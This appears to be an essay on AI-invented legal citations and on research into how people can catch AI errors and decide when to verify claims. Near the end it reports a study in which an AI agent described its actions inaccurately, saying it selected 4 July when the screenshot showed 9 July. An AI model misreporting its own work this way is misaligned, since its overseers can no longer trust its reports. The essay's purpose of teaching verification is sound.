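Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file and can easily do so in the law reports, but some still file invented citations. Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), and to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

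The growth seems to have stopped. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. He also thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered, and that invented material is not a major problem for the courts.

Delays in finding cases may explain part of the fall. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But the database had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, and Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that it was growing by five or six a day. At that rate it would have ended the year with about 780. Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 150 older decisions since then, and he may still find more from the latest quarters. The steep growth of 2025 has clearly ended,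 but it is less certain how far the numbers have fallen.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis that found that people representing themselves accounted for 60% of the US cases. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a precedent, or how to look one up. Lawyers should know both, yet Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 361 US entries involving lawyers by 12 October 2026, up from 207 in all of 2025.

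While apologising for citing invented authorities in an appeal to the Alabama Supreme Court, a lawyer promised in a footnote to one of his filings that "the mistake will not recur". His next sentence cited two more cases that did not exist, according to Yellowhammer News' *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI*. One of the justices wondered whether he had used AI to write the apology. Bloomberg Law's *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Egregious Attorney AI Misuse* reports that the court dismissed the appeal, *Ibach v. Stewart* (2026), ordered the lawyer to pay $17,200 in fees and costs, and referred him to the state bar for possible discipline. Since that decision, on 24 April, he may file in that court only if another lawyer also signs.

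His second mistake is hard to blame on a lack of warning signs, because the first false citations had already shown him that the tool, or his way of using it, was unreliable. He had told the court so in writing. Perhaps he thought of the earlier error as an accident he had dealt with. The new citations seemed normal, and he apparently did not look them up.

The Straits Times describes a similar failure in Louisiana. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a brief that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it through. The judge then found seven quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them. The clerk had done what a checker should do, but the lawyer relied on the program that had made the errors to correct them, and he didn't treat them as evidence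 that the rest of the brief might also be wrong.

When the other side and the court questioned the cases that the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had taken from ChatGPT, the lawyers supplied what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases after others raised doubts. A copy of a decision is excellent evidence that the decision exists only if it comes from the court or a law library.

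### Why courts find these errors

A legal citation is unusually easy to check. It names one document in a public collection, and anyone with access can find out within minutes whether it is there. The opposing lawyer has a reason to look, because a false citation damages the other side's case, and the judge needs to know which precedents are real before relying on them. Both can routinely check every citation, whether or not it looks strange. If they find a false one, the court may describe it in a public decision, where Charlotin can count it.

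Opposing lawyers do not always check each other's citations. The ABA Journal describes a case in which the opposing side apparently learned of the invented citations only when the court raised the matter. In another case, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, which turned out to be false. Each side may assume that the other, or the judge, will check, much as Skitka's pairs of students may have left the monitoring to each other.

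The database therefore counts only some of the errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that judges do not mention every false citation they notice, and that state trial courts, which issue most decisions, seldom publish them where researchers can find them. The count also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

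Some kinds of error are also harder to catch than others. The analysis in Legal Reader covered 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were false descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Looking up the citation exposes an invented case at once. If the brief misdescribes a real case, the same quick check will find the case and may reassure the reader. She has to read the decision to find the error, and perhaps understand a fine point of law.

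This makes the recent fall in cases hard to interpret. Suppose that courts catch 80% of invented cases and 20% of false descriptions, and that lawyers file 100 of each in one year. The courts catch 100 of the 200 errors. If better models then reduce the invented cases to 20 but leave the false descriptions at 100, the courts catch 36 of the 120 errors. The number of errors caught falls by 64%, but the total number falls by only 40%, and the share missed rises from 50% to 70%. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports Charlotin's warning that the risks of AI in litigation go beyond invented material.

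Outside the courts, a text often has no opponent to check it. Scientific American mentions *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on public debate. Its author acknowledged in May 2026 that it contained more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations. Readers have little reason to look up a quotation that sounds right. If it supposedly comes from a private conversation, they can't look it up, and the person quoted may be the only one who can tell that it is false.

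## Which measures make people check more and catch more

Unlike judges and opposing lawyers, most readers of AI text have no reason of their own to look up a citation. Designers and employers have tried to give them reasons through warnings, displays of uncertainty, supporting evidence and accountability. These measures act on different steps. A warning is meant to make a person suspect an error, while a link to a source makes checking easier.

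To judge whether a measure works, it helps to know what share of wrong answers people accept and what share of right answers they accept. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones. After a warning, she accepts 65% of wrong answers and 85% of right ones. She now catches more errors, but she also rejects more right answers, and she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A measure improves discrimination only if people reject more wrong answers without a similar increase in rejections of right ones.

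### Warnings that an answer may be wrong

Many chatbots permanently display a disclaimer that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Adding the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change whether they took its advice.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,223 people read a misleading article written by AI. A disclaimer had no effect. A fuller warning about AI as a source reduced people's general trust in AI-generated information, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's specific claims did reduce that influence, and combining the correction with the warning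 removed it entirely.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. This would make sense if most users already know that chatbots make mistakes, because a disclaimer can at best correct their estimate of how often chatbots are wrong overall.

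More specific warnings seem to work better. In research by Cabrera and colleagues, also covered in the review, people who received descriptions of the kinds of cases where an AI system tended to fail found more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three types of task. Blanchard and colleagues call such warnings promising but stress that the evidence is limited.

An experiment at Boston University suggests that even specific warnings work only for some tasks. According to Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use ChatGPT for related tasks. Students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check the summaries. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the answers to those problems.

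Some students said they already trusted AI to do mathematics, and some said they had too little time to check, as the researchers had set tight time limits to imitate real deadlines. The effort of checking may have mattered too. A student can compare a summary with the original article, but may have to redo a difficult calculation to check it. One significant result and one non-significant result don't prove that the two warnings differed in effect. The experiment measured how often students checked, so it doesn't show that the extra checks caught more errors.

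### Showing which parts of an answer are uncertain

A display of uncertainty is supposed to do what a disclaimer cannot, which is to direct people to the answers or passages most likely to be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three such displays. Their 192 participants had university degrees but no medical jobs, and each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from a language model. Four of the model's answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty information, and the rest saw one of these displays:

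- **A score for the whole answer.** The experimenters asked the model how uncertain it was and drew the result as a red bar.
- **A score for each step of the reasoning.** The model divided its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and gave each a score. Participants saw these as a diagram of connected boxes.
- **Shading on individual words.** The less probable a word had been when the model generated it, the darker its red background.

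The word shading shows where the model could easily have written something else, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is true. A language model may give "illness" and "disease" similar probabilities when both would be correct, and it can produce a false statement in entirely predictable words. The two scores do refer to the truth of the claim, but models tend to be overconfident about their own answers.

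The table gives the percentage of questions for which participants searched the web:

| Display | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 33.2 |
| Score for the whole answer | 21.7 | 33.3 |
| Score for each step | 14.8 | 31.6 |
| Shading on words | 35.4 | 37.2 |

With either kind of score, people searched more often when the model was wrong than when it was right, though for the whole-answer score the significant difference was in how often participants said they had searched. There was no reliable difference with the shading or with no display.

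But the right-hand column shows that people searched about equally often for wrong answers whatever they saw. The scores seem to have reduced searches on right answers without increasing them on wrong ones. That would still help people with limited time, who could use the time saved for other checks. However, people who saw the step-by-step diagram opened links for only 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those without a display, and they used links less even when the model was wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without going elsewhere. If so, the participants were using the model's assessment of its own reliability in place of independent evidence.

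Worse, the shading made people agree with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people without a display, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Perhaps they assumed unshaded words were correct, much as some readers assume a headline without a warning label is true.

None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. The questions were hard, and one participant who said she had checked carefully and felt very confident got only half of them right. The experimenters also chose a balanced mix of high and low uncertainty scores, without selecting for accurate ones. A display that tracked errors more closely might do better, so the experiment is stronger evidence against these displays than against showing uncertainty in general.

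The wording of an answer can also convey uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a field experiment by MIT and the consultancy Accenture in which labels on possible errors and omissions directed users' attention to the content that needed it without making their work less efficient. Such labels depend on someone or something finding the likely errors first, and people may give too little attention to unlabeled text.

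### Making a check cheaper

In most experiments, having an AI system explain its answer either made no difference to overreliance or made it worse, though this was long the usual proposal for helping people notice bad reasoning. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that this was because checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task without help. A person who has to read a passage to check an explanation of it might as well answer the question herself, or save the effort and accept the AI's answer.

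Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. A maze is a good test because following a marked path is much easier than finding one. With an easy maze, people who received explanations overrelied on the AI as much as people who received only answers. As the mazes became harder, explanations began to reduce overreliance, and explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also overrelied less when a correct answer paid more. The researchers conclude that people do weigh effort against gain, so overreliance is not inevitable.

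By this account, an explanation helps only if it reduces the effort of checking, and fluent text from a language model may instead make it easier to accept the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 people who judged details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. The researchers had asked a language model for plausible errors and edited them to match the format of the right answers, so the errors had few superficial warning signs.

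One group could consult the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model. The table gives the results. The last two columns are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Supporting material | Seconds per answer | All answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
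|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 41% | 98% |

People with the explanation worked fastest and missed the most errors. They were as confident as the others and put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1 for people with the full article. The researchers left out articles for which participants had hardly opened the supporting material, so most of these errors came from people who had looked at some of it.

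Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, and the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Explanations led people to accept more wrong answers and more right ones. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, accuracy would have been about 95% with explanations and 90% with the full article. An employer who measured only overall accuracy would then conclude that explanations helped, although people caught far fewer errors with them.

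People given the retrieved paragraphs were not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people given the full article, but they kept most of that ability and took over a quarter less time. They also rejected more right answers that were lists or summaries. The evidence for such answers could be spread over a whole article, so people may not have found support for every part in the paragraphs.

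The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer, so its explanations were poor evidence. Some explanations of wrong answers included objections anyway. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have helped more. Still, many people ask a chatbot to explain an answer it has just given, which is closer to what Irons and colleagues tested.

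Sources seem to help more than explanations in ordinary chatbot answers too. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) reports an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, in which users who checked an AI agent's output through its explanations reported less trust and reliance than those who checked sources. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because users reported their own reliance, and people have good reason to trust an answer more when a source confirms it.

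### Accountability, crews and reminders

People may check more if they will have to answer for the result. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this by having students use an imperfect aid in a flight simulation. Some students knew in advance that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They made fewer omission and commission errors than students who did not have to justify anything. The gauges were always correct, so a student who looked at them could reject a wrong message from the aid without becoming suspicious of right ones. Without such a decisive check, accountability might only make people more cautious.

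In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people know about it before they decide and don't know which answer the audience wants. The audience should also care about accuracy and have a legitimate interest in how people reached their decision. People who learn only after deciding that they are accountable tend to defend their decision, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did when they stood by the invented cases they had cited.

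Accountability has been less effective with professionals. In the 1998 study in which every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message, telling pilots they were accountable did not reduce errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots and lawyers already answer for their mistakes, so reminding them may add little.

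In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested three other measures with professional pilots: flying in two-person crews instead of alone, a briefing on automation bias, and prompts to verify what the automation reported. None significantly reduced errors. Studies with trained pilots are usually small, so modest benefits could have gone undetected, but there was no sign of a large improvement.

In the related experiment with pairs of students, instruction about automation bias did reduce commission errors, but not omission errors. A wrong message can remind people of what they learned, but when the aid gives no message, nothing reminds them to look at the gauges.

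### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them by asking 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, and replace it with something similar in taste. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

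Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers analysed these three designs as one group, and further tests found no significant differences between them. When the AI was wrong, the designs reduced the share of people who followed its choice of ingredient from 64% to 48% and raised the share who found the right one from 8% to 27%. But among people who had no AI, 49% found the right ingredient. If the design that made people choose first had results similar to the other two, many of its participants must have picked the right ingredient and then abandoned it.

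Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. The paper also cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw only part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution.

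*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse. It also says the 2021 experiment required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three designs did. A reader who looked up the reference would find a real paper on the right subject, and would notice the mistake only by reading the method.

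Another measure, asking people to reflect after they see the advice, did well in a recent test. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) had 342 students at one Chinese university answer reasoning questions. All of them gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it. A third then gave a final answer without help, and the rest consulted ChatGPT before giving theirs. Half of those who used ChatGPT also did a brief reflection exercise after the conversation and before their final answer.

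Students who used ChatGPT without the reflection exercise accepted 62.4% of its wrong advice, even though they had committed to an answer beforehand. Students who did the exercise accepted 39.7%, and Ren found no general rejection of the AI's advice. This is evidence that reflection can help people tell good advice from bad. The study provides little evidence about the effect of answering first, because every student did so. It also doesn't show whether reflection leads people to check, because the students were not allowed to search elsewhere. The effect may also fade as people learn to complete the exercise without thinking.

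### Planting errors on purpose

When real errors are rare, an organisation can add artificial ones. Airports do this with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A message tells the screener that it was a test if she reports it, or that she missed it if she doesn't. Screeners therefore see threats much more often than passengers bring them, and they learn about some of their misses.

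The laboratory evidence comes mainly from work that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. They tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. They succeeded by interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. People then remained more willing to report a target after targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

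This measure relaxes the strict standard people adopt when targets are rare, so they catch more knives but also stop more harmless bags. However, planting errors at a low rate may not be enough. If one bag in fifty contained an artificial threat, threats would still be rare by the standards of these experiments. Airports can't easily measure the effect on real bombs, because hardly any passengers carry them.

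Editors can also use planted errors to estimate a checker's detection rate. Suppose an editor adds 40 errors to a long report and a checker finds 30 of them, or 75%. If the checker also finds 12 real errors, the report probably had about 16, so about 4 remain. With only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%, so from 2 to 8 real errors might remain.

The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to notice as the real ones. An editor who plants misspelled names learns only how well the checker finds misspelled names. The editor has to plant errors that look right, as Irons and colleagues did when they asked a model for plausible wrong answers. Planting errors has the same limitation as the training that Bahner and colleagues gave with real failures, because people can only plant the kinds of error they know about. Somebody must also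 keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the report goes out.

### When general distrust is enough

Some measures reduce overreliance without making people better judges of the answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 participants, with advice from a language model, solved logic puzzles or estimated quantities from pictures. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people rely on the model when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after making the wrong choice.

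Forcing had a partly similar effect in the meal experiment. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and 57% of the time with forcing. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, these figures imply that forcing cut correct choices from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right and raised them by 19 percentage points when it was wrong. This estimate is rough, but it shows that forcing helps more when the AI is wrong more often. If the AI had been wrong on only one in twenty questions, the same changes would have lost nearly five correct choices in every hundred and gained about one.

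The measures with the best evidence of helping people tell errors from correct claims are descriptions of where a system fails, Ren's reflection exercise, and the payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Planted errors mainly make people more willing to report a problem. General disclaimers often change only what people say about AI, if they change anything.

Distrust does much less harm when people can settle a doubt. The participants who looked at meals had to choose between their own guess and the AI's, so doubting a right suggestion could lead them to a wrong answer. A lawyer who doubts a real case can look it up in a law library and keep it in the brief, losing only a few minutes.

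## Rules for deciding when to check

Looking up one legal case takes a few minutes, but nobody can spend that long on every claim. A reader can estimate how useful a check would be from how often the source is wrong, how good the check is at finding errors and how much harm an error would do. She can make these estimates without noticing a problem first. If she checked only claims that look wrong, she would miss the errors in claims that seem fine.

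### Weighing a check against its cost

A check helps only if the claim is wrong, the check finds the error, and finding it prevents a loss. Let *e* be the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* the detection rate of the check, *L* the loss that finding the error would prevent, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a five-minute check finds 80% of errors. The check then has a 1.6% chance (2% × 80%) of finding an error. Five minutes divided by 1.6% is 312.5 minutes, so checking saves time on average if an uncaught error would waste more work than that. The table shows how this threshold changes when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

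| Change | Break-even loss in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 312.5 |
| Chance of error 10% instead of 2% | 62.5 |
| Chance of error 0.2% instead of 2% | 3,125 |
| Detection rate 40% instead of 80% | 625 |
| Check takes one minute instead of five | 62.5 |

Readers can often find a quicker way to check a claim, even though they can rarely change how often its source is wrong. Making the check five times quicker lowers the break-even loss as much as a fivefold rise in the error rate would.

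Catching an error saves less than the full harm it would do, because someone still has to correct it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which mathematically models workers who hand tasks to an AI system, therefore includes the work of redoing a task after the worker finds a mistake. If redoing the task takes an hour, the error in the example must waste about 372 minutes to justify the check.

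The model also applies when each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the last. Suppose a five-minute check finds 80% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 90%. The longer check is worthwhile only if an uncaught error would waste more than 2,500 minutes. For most claims, the extra five minutes would be better spent checking something else.

Factories have long used a simpler version of the rule, which assumes a detection rate of 100%. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains how W. Edwards Deming, an expert on quality control, applied it to parts from suppliers. A company should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is greater than the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. Otherwise it should inspect none.

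In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, and the company wasted almost $18 on each 60-circuit set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or spend $500 correcting a mistake later. Checking would save money if more than one transaction in 2,000 was wrong. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so the store should have checked them all.

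Deming assumed that the company tested every finished product, so it would eventually find each bad part and learn what it cost. Readers usually have to guess both the error rate and the loss. A rough guess is often enough, because the loss from an error can range from ten minutes to ten weeks. Only claims near the break-even point need careful estimates.

People can also avoid a loss by discarding a claim or paying for a better source. The simulated users in *PA-User* (2026) accept, verify or discard a claim depending on their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. Likewise, a writer who can't confirm a minor anecdote can leave it out. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) gives an invented example of companies choosing between a cheaper AI model that is wrong 20% of the time and a more expensive one that is wrong 13% of the time. The cheaper model with more checking is the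 better choice until customers with much to lose from an error make up more than about a quarter of the market. Above that share, the more expensive model is better.

### Adding the cost of false alarms

A check can also reject a correct claim, for example because the reader opened the wrong edition of a book. If *f* is the chance that the check rejects a correct claim and *F* is the resulting loss, checking pays when

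*e* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *F*

Suppose the five-minute check wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, and each false alarm wastes 20 minutes. This adds about a minute to the average time spent per check and raises the break-even loss from 312 to about 374 minutes. If each false alarm wasted 200 minutes, the break-even loss would be 925 minutes.

When errors are rare, most of the claims that fail a check are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and the check rejects 16 of them along with 49 of the 980 correct ones. A reader who discarded every rejected claim would make 53 mistakes, counting the four errors the check missed, compared with 20 if she accepted everything. So she should treat a failed check as a reason to look further, which is practical because only 65 claims failed.

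False alarms also add work when people redo whatever fails a check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses programs that repeat a piece of work until a check accepts it. With the figures above, such a program would do each piece about 1.07 times on average, and three quarters of the repeats would replace work that was already correct. About 0.4% of the accepted work would still be wrong.

### Choosing what to check without a warning sign

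Most people won't work through a formula for each claim, but they can follow simple rules to pick out claims where the chance of an error, or the loss from one, is likely to be large.

One rule is to check claims that would do serious harm if they were wrong, especially harm that nobody could undo. A house buyer who gets the estate agent's opening hours wrong can come back tomorrow, but if she sends her deposit to the wrong bank account, she may never recover it. She should therefore confirm the account number by calling a phone number she already had. This rule can fail when the error itself makes the stakes seem low. An officer on the Royal Majesty who believed the GPS thought he was miles from any shoal, where his exact position hardly mattered. People therefore need to judge the stakes by assuming the claim is wrong.

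Another rule is to check the types of claim that are most often wrong, such as figures, quotations, citations and dates. Suppose that 6% of a source's quotations are wrong and each quotation takes two minutes to check, while 1% of its general statements are wrong and each takes 15 minutes. If a check catches 80% of errors, checking a quotation saves time on average when a missed error would waste more than 42 minutes. For a general statement, the threshold is 1,875 minutes.

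Those figures are invented, and measured ones are hard to find. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared types of content. They do cite research by Farquhar and colleagues, who found that AI systems' false answers cluster at the limits of the systems' knowledge. On that evidence, an obscure date may be riskier than a famous one, and the subject may matter as much as the type of claim. This rule is reliable only where someone has measured the difference, which a reader can do herself by checking claims at random. Even then, a correct citation can accompany a false description of the cited work.

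If a conclusion depends on one claim, that claim is worth checking first. Suppose a council report recommends closing a bus route because only 12 people a day use it. If the true number is 120, the recommendation would lose its justification. The report also gives the route's length and the year it opened, but mistakes in those wouldn't affect the recommendation. To find the claims that matter, a reader can imagine each one being false and ask whether she would still accept the conclusion.

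The crucial claim is harder to check when it is unstated, such as the assumption that a passenger count took place during term time rather than the school holidays. A conclusion may also depend on many claims. If it depends on ten, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is wrong, and checking only the most prominent one leaves most of that risk.

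People should also check a claim before others build on it, because errors get harder to correct as they spread. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) describes a Virginia history textbook for fourth-graders that claimed thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. There is no evidence for this. Jackson died in May 1863, and the only Confederate document on drafting Black soldiers dates from the last weeks of the war. The textbook's author had done her research online, and her sources included the Sons of Confederate Veterans website. She could have removed the claim from a draft in a minute, but once the book was in schools, correcting it meant reaching every class that used it.

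Early checks also help when an AI agent, a program that completes tasks in many steps, carries out a long task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should pause so that its user can check its work. If the user checks only at the end, they may have to search for the first wrong step and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. The researchers weighed that time against the time spent on extra checks.

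Zhou and colleagues tested their method with 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checking along the way cut task time by about 14% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The experiment did not compare the calculated checkpoints with evenly spaced ones, so it is better evidence for checking during a task than for this particular schedule. The method also treats all earlier steps as correct once the user approves a later one, but in a written argument a true conclusion can follow a false step. A writer who checks too early will also spend time on claims she later cuts, so a good time to check is just before she passes the text on.

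Finally, a reader can decide what to check before she starts reading. An editor might resolve to look up every quotation and every third figure in a report. Then she won't skip a check because a claim sounds confident, or stop because the first few claims were right. The plan should name the evidence to check against. The Royal Majesty's officers had to check their position every 30 minutes, but they did not have to use anything except the GPS. But a fixed plan covers only the problems its author foresaw, and people may follow it without paying attention, like the students who opened all the right readings and did not take them in.

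### Learning the error rate from random checks

To use these rules well, a person needs to know how often a source is wrong. Checking only suspicious claims won't tell her, as the invented source with mostly hidden errors showed. She has to check some claims chosen at random, for example by numbering them and using a random number generator. Before checking each one, she should write down whether it looks wrong. She can then estimate how often claims that look fine are wrong. If she checks 300 such claims and finds eight errors, her estimate is 2.7%, though the true rate could easily be from about 1% to 5%.

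A person checking claims will often find no errors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a rule for complications that none of their patients has had. If *n* is above 30, then after *n* operations without the complication, the upper limit on its rate is 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

The rule works for claims too. If a share *e* of a source's claims are wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 3%, the chance of 100 clean checks is just under 5%. So even if 100 random checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. To bring that figure down to 1%, she would need 300 clean checks. At five minutes each, they would take 25 hours, which she could spread over five months by doing two checks a day.

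According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule assumes that the events are independent, each has only two possible outcomes, and the probability stays constant. For claims, this means one error doesn't make another more likely, every claim counts as either right or wrong, and the source doesn't get better or worse during the checks. A new author or an updated AI model can change the error rate, so old checks may be of little use for judging new claims. Deming's rule has the same limitation. SPC for Excel warns that even a company that shouldn't inspect every part has to keep inspecting some to make sure the supplier's quality is stable.

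The calculation also assumes that the checks catch every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, 100 clean checks are consistent with an error rate as high as about 3.7%, and if they catch only half, about 6%. An organisation can estimate the detection rate by planting errors.

The true error rate is probably below the 3% limit, so using 3% to decide whether to check would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such conservative estimates can backfire in later decisions. For example, if a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, someone who used 3% would check whenever an error would waste more than 208 minutes. If the true rate were 0.5%, the check would save time on average only when an error would waste more than 1,250 minutes.

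The paper recommends combining the results of the checks with what the reader already knows. Suppose her experience of similar sources is equivalent to about 100 earlier checks that found two errors. Adding 100 clean checks makes two errors in 200, so her estimate is 1%. Estimating is harder for someone who knows nothing about similar sources, because two standard ways of representing complete ignorance give about 1% and 0.5% for the same 100 clean checks.

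Random checks are better for measuring errors than for removing them. Suppose a report contains ten errors and a reader checks a random tenth of its claims. Each error has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is 0.9^10, or about 35%. She has about a 65% chance of checking at least one error, and about a 57% chance of finding at least one if her checks catch 80% of the errors they cover. But on average, the sample contains only one of the ten errors.

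These figures assume that she selects each claim separately. If she instead checks one whole chapter out of ten, and all ten errors are in the same chapter, her check has only a 10% chance of including any of them.

An error she finds in a random check is more informative than one she noticed because it looked odd. One error in a random tenth of the report suggests about ten in the whole, so she has good reason to check the rest.

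### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if the evidence would probably have been different had the claim been wrong. Evidence fails this test when it shares a source with the claim, when the checker already knows what answer to expect, or when the source of the evidence is likely to make the same mistake as the source of the claim.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a second source confirms it. If the second source worked independently, it might agree 95% of the time when the claim is right and make the same mistake only 2% of the time when it is wrong. The chance of error then falls to about 0.2%. But if the second source copies from the first source half the time, the chance of error falls only to 5.5%. If it always copies, the chance of error stays at 10%, even if a third and fourth source copied the claim as well.

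When the possible error is large, a check's independence matters more than its precision. The Royal Majesty's Loran-C receiver was probably less accurate than a working GPS, but it could easily have revealed an error of 17 miles. Whether a check is independent depends on the kind of error. The two receivers used different signals, so a broken GPS antenna could not affect both, but neither could have revealed a shoal drawn in the wrong place on the chart.

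Records that a system keeps of its own actions need particular care. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between what an AI agent reported doing and what it did. In one case, the agent reported selecting 4 July as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who checked only the agent's list of actions would have approved the wrong date.

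People can make their checks more independent by working out an answer before they look at the claim. For example, a nurse can work out a dose before her colleague tells her what is in the syringe. A reader with two articles that agree can check where each got its information. If both cite the same press release, she has only one source.

### Lateral reading

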